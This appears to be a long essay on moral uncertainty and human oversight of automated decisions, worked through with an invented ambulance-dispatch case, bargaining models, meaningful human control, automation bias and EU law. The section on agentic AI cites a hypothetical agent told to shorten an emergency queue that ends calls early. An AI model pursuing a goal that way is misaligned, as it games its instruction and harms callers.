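| Human decides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Human reviews all | 10 − 12c | 9.4 | 4 | **1.6** | −0.8 |
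| Human on request | 17 − 23c | 15.85 | **5.5** | 0.9 | −3.7 |
| Machine alone | 20 − 50c | **17.5** | −5 | −15 | −25 |

Letting the machine decide alone is best until c reaches 3/27, or about 0.11, where 20 − 50c equals 17 − 23c. Providing a human on request is best from there to about 0.64, and human review of every decision is best from 0.64 to about 0.83. Above that, the dispatchers should decide. The director therefore doesn't need a precise credence. If hers is between 0.2 and 0.6, she should provide a dispatcher on request, assuming callers can reach one in practice.

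Choosing an arrangement that is not the best on any theory she believes may be less odd than it seems, because people accept this kind of choice when they are unsure of the facts. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses a well-known example. A flood threatens 100 miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. If the right shaft is blocked, everyone is saved. If the wrong one is blocked, everyone drowns. If neither is blocked, ten die. Blocking either shaft would be reckless, so the right choice is to block neither, even though that is certain not to be the best option.

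MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should handle moral uncertainty the same way we handle uncertainty about facts. They imagine Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating an animal that is a person would be wrong, but not sure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether she lacks a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different methods, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat the chicken, which seems absurd.

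It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths hold necessarily. The thousandth digit of pi is also necessarily what it is, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

### Comparing the two scales

Suppose the director doubles all the duty scores, to 0, −4, −12 and −60. The duty theory still ranks the arrangements in the same order, and the gaps between them keep the same proportions. But at a credence of 0.5, the expected score falls from 5.5 to 2.5 for a human on request and only from 4 to 3 for human review. The director should now choose human review, even though she has learned nothing new about lives or duties. Doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling the odds that the duty theory is right, from 1:1 to 2:1.

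The answer therefore depends on how the two scales compare. The original scores assume that removing the dispatchers is as bad on the duty theory as 30 deaths are on the outcome theory. Critics doubt that any such figure could be correct. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that moral systems are different ways of viewing reality, so they can't be compared directly. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of an absolutist theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. These two theories have no obvious common scale.

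The objection is weaker when the two theories share some judgments. If saving a life is equally important on both, the director can use a life as the unit of comparison and ask how many lives the duty theory would let her give up to have a human decide. A deontologist who believes in thresholds should have an answer, but an absolutist won't. Even the deontologist who believes in thresholds might deny that saving a life is equally important on both theories.

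The director could also rescale the theories to give them equal influence. One way is to make the gap between the best and worst scores the same for both. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely all the scores spread around their average. At a credence of 0.5, both methods favour a human on request, whether the director starts with the original duty scores or the doubled ones.

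But rescaling can make the choice depend on options that nobody would consider. Suppose a consultant adds a fifth arrangement, in which the software decides alone and the service also sells recordings of the calls. It saves no more lives than the dispatchers do and scores −300 on the duty theory. To make the distance from best to worst equal on both theories, the director must now divide the duty scores by 15. Machine alone then becomes the best choice at a credence of 0.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest measuring the spread only over options that no alternative improves on for every theory at once, which would exclude the consultant's proposal.

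Equalising the spread also assumes that the decision is equally important under both theories. If a missing dispatcher is only a minor discourtesy under the duty theory, rescaling makes it count as much as 20 deaths.

A more modest approach is to check whether the choice of scale changes the answer. With the original scores, a human on request is the best option for credences from about 0.11 to 0.64. With the doubled scores, the range is about 0.06 to 0.47. A director with a credence of 0.3 can ignore the difference, because a human on request is best on both scales. If her credence is 0.55, the best option depends on the scale, so she should record which one she used and why.

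### Bargaining between imaginary delegates

Nick Bostrom suggested a method that needs no common scale. The director imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what the parliament decides.

Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group then has some chance of winning, so a majority has a reason to offer it concessions. The director picks the option with the most votes instead of holding the lottery, so she never has to act on an unpopular option that won by luck. The delegates must believe the lottery is real, which the director can stipulate because they are imaginary.

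Suppose the director's credence is 0.5, so each theory has 50 of the 100 delegates. If they fail to agree, each side votes for its favourite, and the lottery is a coin toss between machine alone and human dispatchers. The average result is 10 on the outcome theory and −15 on the duty theory. A human on request gives 17 and −6, which is better for both sides, so they can all vote for it. Human review gives the outcome delegates 10, the same as the coin toss, so they gain nothing by accepting it. A compromise that gives half the calls to the software and half to the dispatchers also yields 10 and −15, the same as the coin toss for both sides.

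Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise with a formula based on John Nash's work. For two theories, the director should choose the option that maximises

(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2).

She calculates each gain from the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. With equal credences, she can multiply the gains. Compared with the coin toss, a human on request gains 7 and 9, for a product of 63. Human review gains 0 and 13, for a product of 0. If she doubles the duty scores, the products become 126 and 0, so a human on request still has the higher product. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by the same positive number never changes which option has the highest product.

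At a credence of 0.1 in the duty theory, the outcome theory has 90 delegates. The lottery then scores 18 on the outcome theory and −27 on the duty theory, so the outcome delegates would reject providing a human dispatcher on request, which scores only 17 on their theory. But the delegates could propose a new option, such as letting the software decide alone on half the calls and providing a dispatcher on request for the rest. If the scores are proportional to the number of calls, this option scores 18.5 and −18, which is better than the lottery on both theories.

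Bargaining takes no account of the stakes when there are only two options, because the delegates have nothing to trade. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, considers someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, but 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. With the lottery as the disagreement point, he should eat meat with a probability of 90% under the formula, however serious the wrong might be. If he maximised expected choiceworthiness instead, he would probably refrain.

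The choice of disagreement point can also determine the answer, and nothing really happens when imaginary delegates fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, three of which give these results in the dispatch example:

| If the delegates fail to agree | Outcome score | Duty score | Choice when c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between the two favourites | 10 | −15 | Human on request |
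| Worst score on each theory | 0 | −30 | Human on request |
| The service keeps its dispatchers | 0 | 0 | Human decides |

If the service keeps its dispatchers when the delegates disagree, any change is a loss according to the duty theory, so the duty delegates would block every change, even if the director's credence in their theory was only 0.01. In a service that already let the software decide alone, the outcome delegates would have the same power. The service's past practice shouldn't settle the moral question, so the lottery is a better disagreement point.

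The result may also change if the director combines several decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to homeless people and giving it to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing does. If she applies the formula to each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should follow each theory on the decision that matters more under that theory, so she lets the two people die and gives the money to reduce the risk of extinction.

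Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bargain over whatever plans she can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily consider both decisions together, but she can't plan the rest of her life at once. This is reasonable advice for an individual, but it is less useful to an ambulance service, which could bargain over dispatch alone or together with staffing and budget, and might choose whichever led to the answer it wanted.

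Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the formula can rate dividing a charitable budget no higher than flipping a weighted coin to decide who gets all of it. Few people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin. Their 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), was more favourable. As quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, it found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

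### Theories with enormous stakes

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory that the director thinks is almost certainly false can determine her choice if its scores are large enough. Suppose that on some theory, letting software decide a single call without a person is as bad as letting someone die. On this theory, machine alone would score −100,000 a year and human review would score 0. If the director had a credence of one in 10,000 in this theory and put the rest in the outcome theory, human review would still come out better than machine alone.

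Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10 billion billion insects are alive at any time, so she spends nearly all her time and money helping them.

One reply is that she may be right to do so. Expected utility theory, the standard method for uncertainty about facts, also lets tiny chances of enormous benefits dominate, and the alternatives have serious faults too. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's argument that a method which avoids fanaticism must either be too timid about large stakes or give inconsistent rankings. Their own parliament can give inconsistent rankings, since with three equally likely theories it may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

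Bargaining gives some protection, because a theory's number of delegates depends on the director's credence and not on the size of the theory's scores. One delegate in 10,000 can't demand much if a lottery decides the matter when bargaining fails. The director should also ask whether she really has a credence of one in 10,000. If she did, she ought to be alarmed whenever a recorded phone menu sends a caller to the wrong queue with no one consulted. If such menus have never troubled her, she may have written down that number only because zero seemed closed-minded.

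### Duties that have no score

If the director gives a breach of an absolute duty a score of minus infinity, any arrangement with some risk of a breach also has an expected score of minus infinity, however small her credence in the duty. All four arrangements probably carry some risk of a breach, so she can't use expected scores to rank them. A very large finite penalty avoids this, but then enough lives could outweigh the duty, which an absolutist denies. Nash's formula has the same problem because it also needs scores.

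For theories that only rank options, the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a voting rule called the Borda count. With four options, an option gets three points if a theory ranks it first, two if second, one if third and none if last. The director multiplies the points from each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option. Suppose she is equally confident in the outcome theory and in an absolutist theory that puts the duty first and counts lives only to break ties.

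| Arrangement | Points on the outcome theory | Points on the absolutist theory | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Human reviews all | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Human on request | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Machine alone | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Human review wins, and nobody had to decide how many lives the duty is worth. However, the method treats a gap of three lives the same as a gap of ten. Adding a fifth arrangement that barely differs from one of the four can also change the totals. The Borda count is therefore a fallback for theories without scores, and is much worse than using scores when they are available.

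### Whether moral uncertainty affects what anyone ought to do

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject all these methods. They think people ought to do what the correct moral theory requires, even if those people don't believe it. On this view, if callers have a right to a human decision, the director's doubts don't weaken that right.

One of Harman's arguments is that if someone's beliefs affected what he ought to do, a sincere false belief might excuse terrible acts. Hitler would not be innocent just because he was certain that the Holocaust was right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that certainty alone excuses nobody. But they think it unfair to blame someone who has considered the facts and arguments as well as she can, still can't tell what is right, and accepts a small wrong to avoid the risk of a grave one.

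Weatherson compares moral uncertainty with uncertainty about one's own good. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful, but he won't enjoy it. He thinks it unlikely but possible that seeing beautiful things is still good for him. He would lose nothing by visiting, so if this kind of uncertainty mattered, he ought to go in. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking home. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that Bob would lose something by visiting, because he could be enjoying himself elsewhere. They think that if he had two equally easy routes home and only one passed great architecture, he should take that one.

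The director might also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that she move up through these levels of uncertainty until she reaches a principle she doesn't doubt. Hardly anybody has doubts at every level, and anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same regress.

Harman and Weatherson's view gives the director little guidance, since she would follow the correct theory if she knew which it was. But they are right that a reasonable choice doesn't cancel anyone's rights. If she provides a dispatcher on request and the duty theory is correct, callers who never spoke to a person have still been wronged, even though she doesn't deserve blame.

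### Compromise between people who disagree

A director who is unsure of her own view has a different problem from a board whose members disagree. Suppose five members are certain of the outcome theory and five are certain of the duty theory. Their average credence in the duty theory is 0.5, so the calculation favors making a human available on request. But each member is certain, so none has a reason to hedge. All ten think the arrangement is a mistake, and they need some other reason to accept it.

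*Moral uncertainty and public justification* describes its two subjects as closely related problems that have led to very different research programmes. Moral uncertainty theorists study how a person should act given her own moral doubts, while public reason liberals study how people with conflicting moral views can justify common rules to one another.

Real people can also exploit methods that work well for imaginary delegates. A board member who privately gives machine alone a score of −30 could announce −3,000, and his view would then count for more under expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord's delegates don't know that the lottery isn't real, but a real board would soon find out. And if the service keeps its dispatchers until the board agrees on a change, members who prefer dispatchers can keep them by withholding agreement.

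The board therefore needs a fair procedure. It should hear from callers and dispatchers, because the decision affects them, and all its members should see the same estimates of deaths and waiting times. Neither side should control what happens if the talks fail, so the board might agree beforehand to let an outside arbitrator decide. Members who lose under such a procedure have a reason to accept the decision even if they still think it is wrong.

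People who disagree can also gain from what Toby Ord calls moral trade. The members who favour the software might accept human review of emergency calls if the others let it schedule routine hospital transfers alone. Nobody has to become less certain for this to work. Each side then owes it to the other to keep the bargain, whereas the director has no such obligation to a theory and can recalculate whenever her credences change.

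## Dividing authority between people and machines

The divided board could also bargain over who does what on each emergency call. Members who judge the system by the number of deaths would keep most of the software's advantage, and members who believe in a duty to callers would keep a person involved. Many laws, based on the same hope, require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the machine's decision. Whether the compromise satisfies either side depends on what that person does. Callers get no human judgment of their case if the dispatcher approves everything the software recommends, and more of them die if the dispatcher often overrules its good choices.

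### People set the aims and the machine applies them

People can make the moral choices in advance and leave the machine to apply them. The directors of the ambulance service might decide how long a patient in severe pain may wait so that patients who are more likely to die can be treated first, and whether age should affect priority. The software would then estimate the facts of each call and rank it by those rules.

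This division of authority serves the duty to have people make moral judgments. It reduces welfare very little compared with letting the machine decide alone, because no one delays or changes individual decisions.

But nobody considers the particular caller, so the design doesn't satisfy Susienka's demand that someone bear the weight of the decision about that caller. Directors also can't foresee every case. They could have the software pass unusual calls to a dispatcher, but it would have to identify those calls correctly, and it may assign high confidence to a call it has misheard.

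### Approval and veto

If a dispatcher has to approve every decision, someone can consider each caller and answer for the result. Among the designs in which software proposes the decision, this one best serves the duties of recognition and responsibility. In the dispatch example, it leads to ten more deaths a year than letting the software decide alone, but ten fewer than having dispatchers work without software.

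When a supervisor has a veto, the software sends the ambulance at once, and the supervisor, who is watching the calls, can stop or redirect the ambulance. This causes less delay and serves the duty to protect callers from mistakes a person could spot, but most callers get no human attention.

A veto can easily do more harm than good when the machine is usually right. The dispatch software misjudges 4% of calls, or 4,000 a year. Suppose the supervisor stops 30% of those errors, or 1,200, but also overrules one in ten of the 96,000 correct decisions, adding 9,600 errors. To break even, she could overrule no more than one correct decision in 80, assuming every error does equal harm.

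One kind of error often does more harm than another, so it can help to limit a veto to the more harmful kind. An insurer could let its clerks overturn refusals of life-saving treatment but not approvals. This veto could be worthwhile even if most vetoes were wrong, because a wrong one would cost the insurer money while a right one might save a life. Limiting the veto this way is harder for the ambulance service, because sending an ambulance to one caller sooner may make another wait.

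### Human review on request

Under review on request, the machine's decision stands unless the affected person asks for a human review. In the dispatch example, three more people die each year under this arrangement than if the machine decided alone. Review on request serves the duty to hear people's objections and to correct mistakes in their individual cases. An insurer can delay a refusal until a reviewer has heard the patient's response, but a man with chest pain has no time to appeal a dispatch decision.

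In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) objects that many people have neither the knowledge nor the means to use such a right. Those who do use it may wait a long time for a remedy while the wrong decision harms them.

Michigan's experience still shows why people want a human check. In October 2013 the state began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. By 2015 the program had labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were false, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. When officials worked with the program, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. The two groups of claims may have differed, so the officials' involvement may not fully explain the lower error rate. A check that still leaves nearly half of the accusations false can't justify using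 the program.

Appeals can also add errors, as Huq warned, and Psyche uses school grades to show how. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and estimated the results of 175,000 students, partly from past data. Psyche's example supposes that it had allowed appeals, and that mostly wealthy parents had used them, including many whose children deserved their low grades. If reviewers gave in to some of these parents, errors would rise, while poorer students with unfairly low grades would keep them.

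An organisation can reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of decisions as well as the ones people contest.

### Opting out and excluding machines

An opt-out, which lets someone choose a human decision-maker beforehand, serves the duty to obtain people's consent. If a tenth of callers chose dispatchers, the ambulance service should expect six preventable deaths a year among them instead of four. Because callers compete for the same ambulances, some of the extra deaths might be among people who had chosen the software. An opt-out is easier to defend in breast screening, where a woman who asks for human readers affects other women mainly by using up radiologists' time.

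The choice also has to be real. If refusing the software adds six months to the wait for an answer, a housing applicant's agreement to use it means little.

Excluding machines from a kind of decision gives people the firmest assurance. It suits duties that the affected person can't waive alone, such as a duty to the public to have a person condemn an offender. But it gives up the whole benefit of delegation, which is 20 lives a year in the dispatch example. It is also hard to enforce. A judge may write her entire sentencing decision herself, but a program's summary of the case may have determined which facts she noticed.

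### What makes human control meaningful

A person can take part in a decision without controlling it. Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what it would require of any autonomous system. They proposed two necessary conditions:

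- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also that others may hold her responsible for those effects.

A system meets the tracking condition only if it would have behaved differently had the relevant facts or reasons been different, so good results alone don't prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that reliably distinguished pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Dispatch software might likewise learn to rank calls by traffic noise because many serious calls in its records came from roadsides. It might do well on average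 and still rank a quiet call from a bedroom far too low.

Under the tracing condition, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. For a machine, the person who made the earlier choice must understand both the machine's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. Suppose the engineers know that the dispatch software misinterprets drunk callers' speech, but assume that any deaths are the service's responsibility. The director knows that people will hold her responsible, but believes that the software works for every caller. Neither the engineers nor the director has both kinds of understanding, so the service has a responsibility gap.

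On this account, people can have meaningful control without deciding each case. Directors might have it with no dispatcher present if they chose the aims, tested the software and understood its weaknesses, but dispatchers who press "approve" by reflex do not. People can also gain control by changing the machine's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists can't enter.

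Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct, since an insurer could fully control software that it uses to refuse valid claims. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons are relevant. A hospital manager may want to cut costs while a patient wants a hearing, and people who disagree about whose reasons matter more will also disagree about whether the hospital's software is under control. The account therefore can't settle the dispute between welfare and duty, but it explains why adding a reviewer may satisfy neither side.

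*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make both conditions harder to meet than the original framework allows for. An agent may respond perfectly to the reasons closest to its task but not to more distant ones. For example, if a manager told an agent to shorten the queue of emergency calls, it might end calls early.

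### Whether people and machines decide better together

Someone who cares about outcomes wants to know whether the person improves on the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

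In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and two of their findings reappeared. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers.

| | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, up to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes collected | 370 | 1,955 |
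| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The invented ambulance figures follow the same pattern.

For delegation, the averages matter less than whether people or the AI performed better alone. In the earlier experiments, when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Human approval therefore tends to reduce performance in the cases where the welfare argument for delegation is strongest.

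One set of experiments shows how this can happen. People and an AI classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and were tested the same way on pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely identify fake reviews had little basis for overruling a program that was better at it.

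These results don't settle what an ambulance service or a court should do. They varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers doing tasks with nothing at stake. Average scores are also a poor guide to rare disasters, which a human veto may prevent even if it slightly reduces overall accuracy. Using the better of the human and AI scores as the baseline, chosen after the experiment, makes that baseline look slightly too good, because chance affects both scores. This bias is smallest when the AI is far ahead, so it probably doesn't explain the largest losses.

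The 2026 figures need extra caution because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow a comparison with AI alone, and the experiments that included one may be unusual. The AI agents that collected the data may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

Giving people and machines different parts of the task looks more promising than having a person check the machine's whole decision. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they are weak evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations with some division of labour did better than other combinations. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not explain the better results.

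The Swedish breast-screening trial also divided the work, but it had no group in which software read the scans alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewing a machine's decisions is often harder than making those decisions oneself. Organisations usually adopt a machine because it performs better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes. A dispatcher, for example, has to assess the call herself and also judge whether the software is using information she doesn't have.

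People who oversee a machine tend to defer to it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Green cites a study in which London police checked matches from a live facial-recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and neither do instructions to verify the machine's output.

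Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe.

Green objects to human discretion because people often override the machine in the wrong cases. He thinks officials who don't trust a program without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. But a program can be excellent on most cases and fail in a few that people easily recognise, such as a call in a language it can't process. Green himself mentions an American child-welfare agency whose staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. Human review makes sense where the reviewer has information the machine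 lacks and can tell when it matters.

Explaining the machine's output is a less certain remedy. Some studies that Green cites found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when its output was explained. These findings may be compatible. If explanations make people agree with the machine more often, they will help when the machine is usually right and harm when it is wrong.

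A better-supported technique is to ask the reviewer for her own judgment before she sees the machine's. Green reports that this can improve joint decisions, but it takes time that a dispatcher with three callers waiting may not have.

Green's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and much of it concerns simple predictive tools. The results for generative AI suggest that the problem persists with newer systems.

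### How a reviewer takes the blame

Suppose a dispatcher has a few seconds to approve each of the software's recommendations, and a man dies after she approves a wrong one. Her name is in the log, and both the director who set the time limit and the company that sold the software can say that a human made the final decision. A reviewer in this position becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish termed a "moral crumple zone".

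In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) illustrate the loss of control with the example of a recruiter who uses software to rate job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post and give her too little time to read the applications herself. Nobody has taught her that the software is unsuitable for some posts. She can honestly say why she relied on its ratings, but her reasons don't justify rejecting anyone. A rejected applicant may also be entitled to an explanation from her but not from her managers, whose choices mattered more.

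Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his commander. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they chose to put such a system into use.

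The detective was still at fault, since no careful officer would arrest someone on that evidence alone. A reasonable way to divide the blame is to ask whether a careful person with the same training, information and time would have caught the error. If so, the reviewer was negligent. If most careful people would have missed it, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the review. In either case, leaders who knew how often the system failed are also accountable for using it.

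Reviewers have some duties before any particular case arises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot must check beforehand whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A dispatcher could refuse to act as reviewer if she can't see why the software chose a particular ambulance. But she may lose her job for refusing, so the director has a stronger duty to check whether dispatchers can see the reasons for the software's choices.

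Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, doubts that human reviewers can ever keep up with a machine's decisions. He argues that if an organisation had enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own, they could have made the decisions without the machine. This goes too far, because software can still help people who decide carefully, as it did the Swedish radiologists. But the objection is fair against any plan that promises both careful review and the savings from a very small staff.

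Green would shift the main check from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would have to justify the system in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the arrangement. It also takes time, and if the system is better than the officials it would replace, the officials' errors will harm people during the delay. A limited trial could produce the evidence while reducing that harm.

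### What the law requires

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three main forms of protection in laws and official guidelines: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain decisions. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version of these rights. It also warns that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is often unclear.

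Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines the first two forms. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that machines make alone, when these have legal or similarly significant effects. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, notes exceptions based on contracts, national laws and consent. In some of these cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. China's 2021 data protection law and some American state laws contain similar rights.

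Article 22's weakness is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, whose involvement may take the decision outside the rule. European and British regulators have said that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement, but Green objects that none of the policies he examined defines meaningful review well enough to identify it. Any ban on firing people by AI alone, which California's legislators have pursued, would have the same problem. A manager who signed 50 dismissals without reading them would comply with the wording but give the workers no protection.

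The EU has not yet changed Article 22. On 21 October 2026 its member states agreed on a negotiating position on wider changes to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before it and the member states could negotiate the final text with the European Commission (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). On 17 November the German news site Netzpolitik still described the changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

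Some of the proposals could affect human review indirectly, because people need information to contest a decision. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR to request their data and defend their rights at work. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the member states' position would let an organisation treat such requests as excessive if it could show that someone intended to abuse the right, for instance by sending many similar requests only to cause harm. Netzpolitik reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

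Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This comes closer to meaningful control than Article 22 does, but a tired reviewer who is able to resist automation bias may still fail to. The duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

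Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of AI is likely to have a high impact, although software may advise that person. In 2022 the White House published principles under which people should be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate", as The Regulatory Review notes, but that phrase leaves the hardest cases open. Lobel objects to the trend toward requiring human involvement because legislators insist on it most where the stakes are highest, even though she thinks automation has proved effective in many of those areas.

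### Signs that oversight is empty, and what to measure

An override rate near zero is a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret without the machine's error rate. If the dispatch software misjudges 4% of calls and dispatchers change 0.2% of its decisions, they correct at most one in 20 of its errors. If the software misjudged only 0.1% of calls, at least half of the changes made at the same override rate would be mistakes. Setting a minimum override rate would be a bad remedy, because reviewers could meet it by changing good decisions.

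The time available per case is easier to interpret. A clerk who approves 600 insurance refusals in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If a medical file takes ten minutes to read, she isn't reading the files.

A reviewer may also lack the power to disagree. She may need a supervisor's permission to reject the machine's output, or lose a bonus if checking it slows her down. Some agencies require a written reason for every override, which can prevent careless changes. But if reviewers can agree without giving a reason, the rule also makes agreement easier than disagreement. An organisation could ask for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and agreements.

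To test whether review improves decisions, the ambulance service could put wrong outputs into simulated calls and record how many the dispatchers catch. It should also record how many correct outputs they reject. The two rates together would show whether a veto prevents more errors than it causes. The service should not plant errors in real calls, since a missed one could kill somebody.

The service could also ask dispatchers for their own choice on some calls before showing them the software's. It could then count how often dispatchers switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's choice, and how often they switch from wrong to right. For decisions that can safely wait, an organisation could randomly assign cases to the machine, to people or to both together, and compare the results.

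Someone who believes in a duty to callers will want different measurements, because good outcomes don't show that anyone received a person's judgment. The service could record how many people asked for a dispatcher, how many reached one in time, and whether that dispatcher could change the decision. An insurer could check whether its reviewers' reasons ever mention what the patient told them. Both should also test whether staff can stop the machine, for example by having a night-shift dispatcher switch to manual dispatch in a drill without asking permission.

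## Two cases worked through: pretrial detention and autonomous weapons

American courts have already run tests like the ones an ambulance service would need. In Wisconsin and Utah, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a program's advice about whether to release someone before trial. Armies have published nothing comparable about weapons that choose their own targets. Both disputes can still be worked through in the same steps: estimating the effect on welfare, listing the duties on each side, testing whether they really conflict, settling any conflict that remains, and dividing the authority.

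### Bail in New York: a simulated gain

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Often the judge sets cash bail, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) tested whether software could predict this better than judges.

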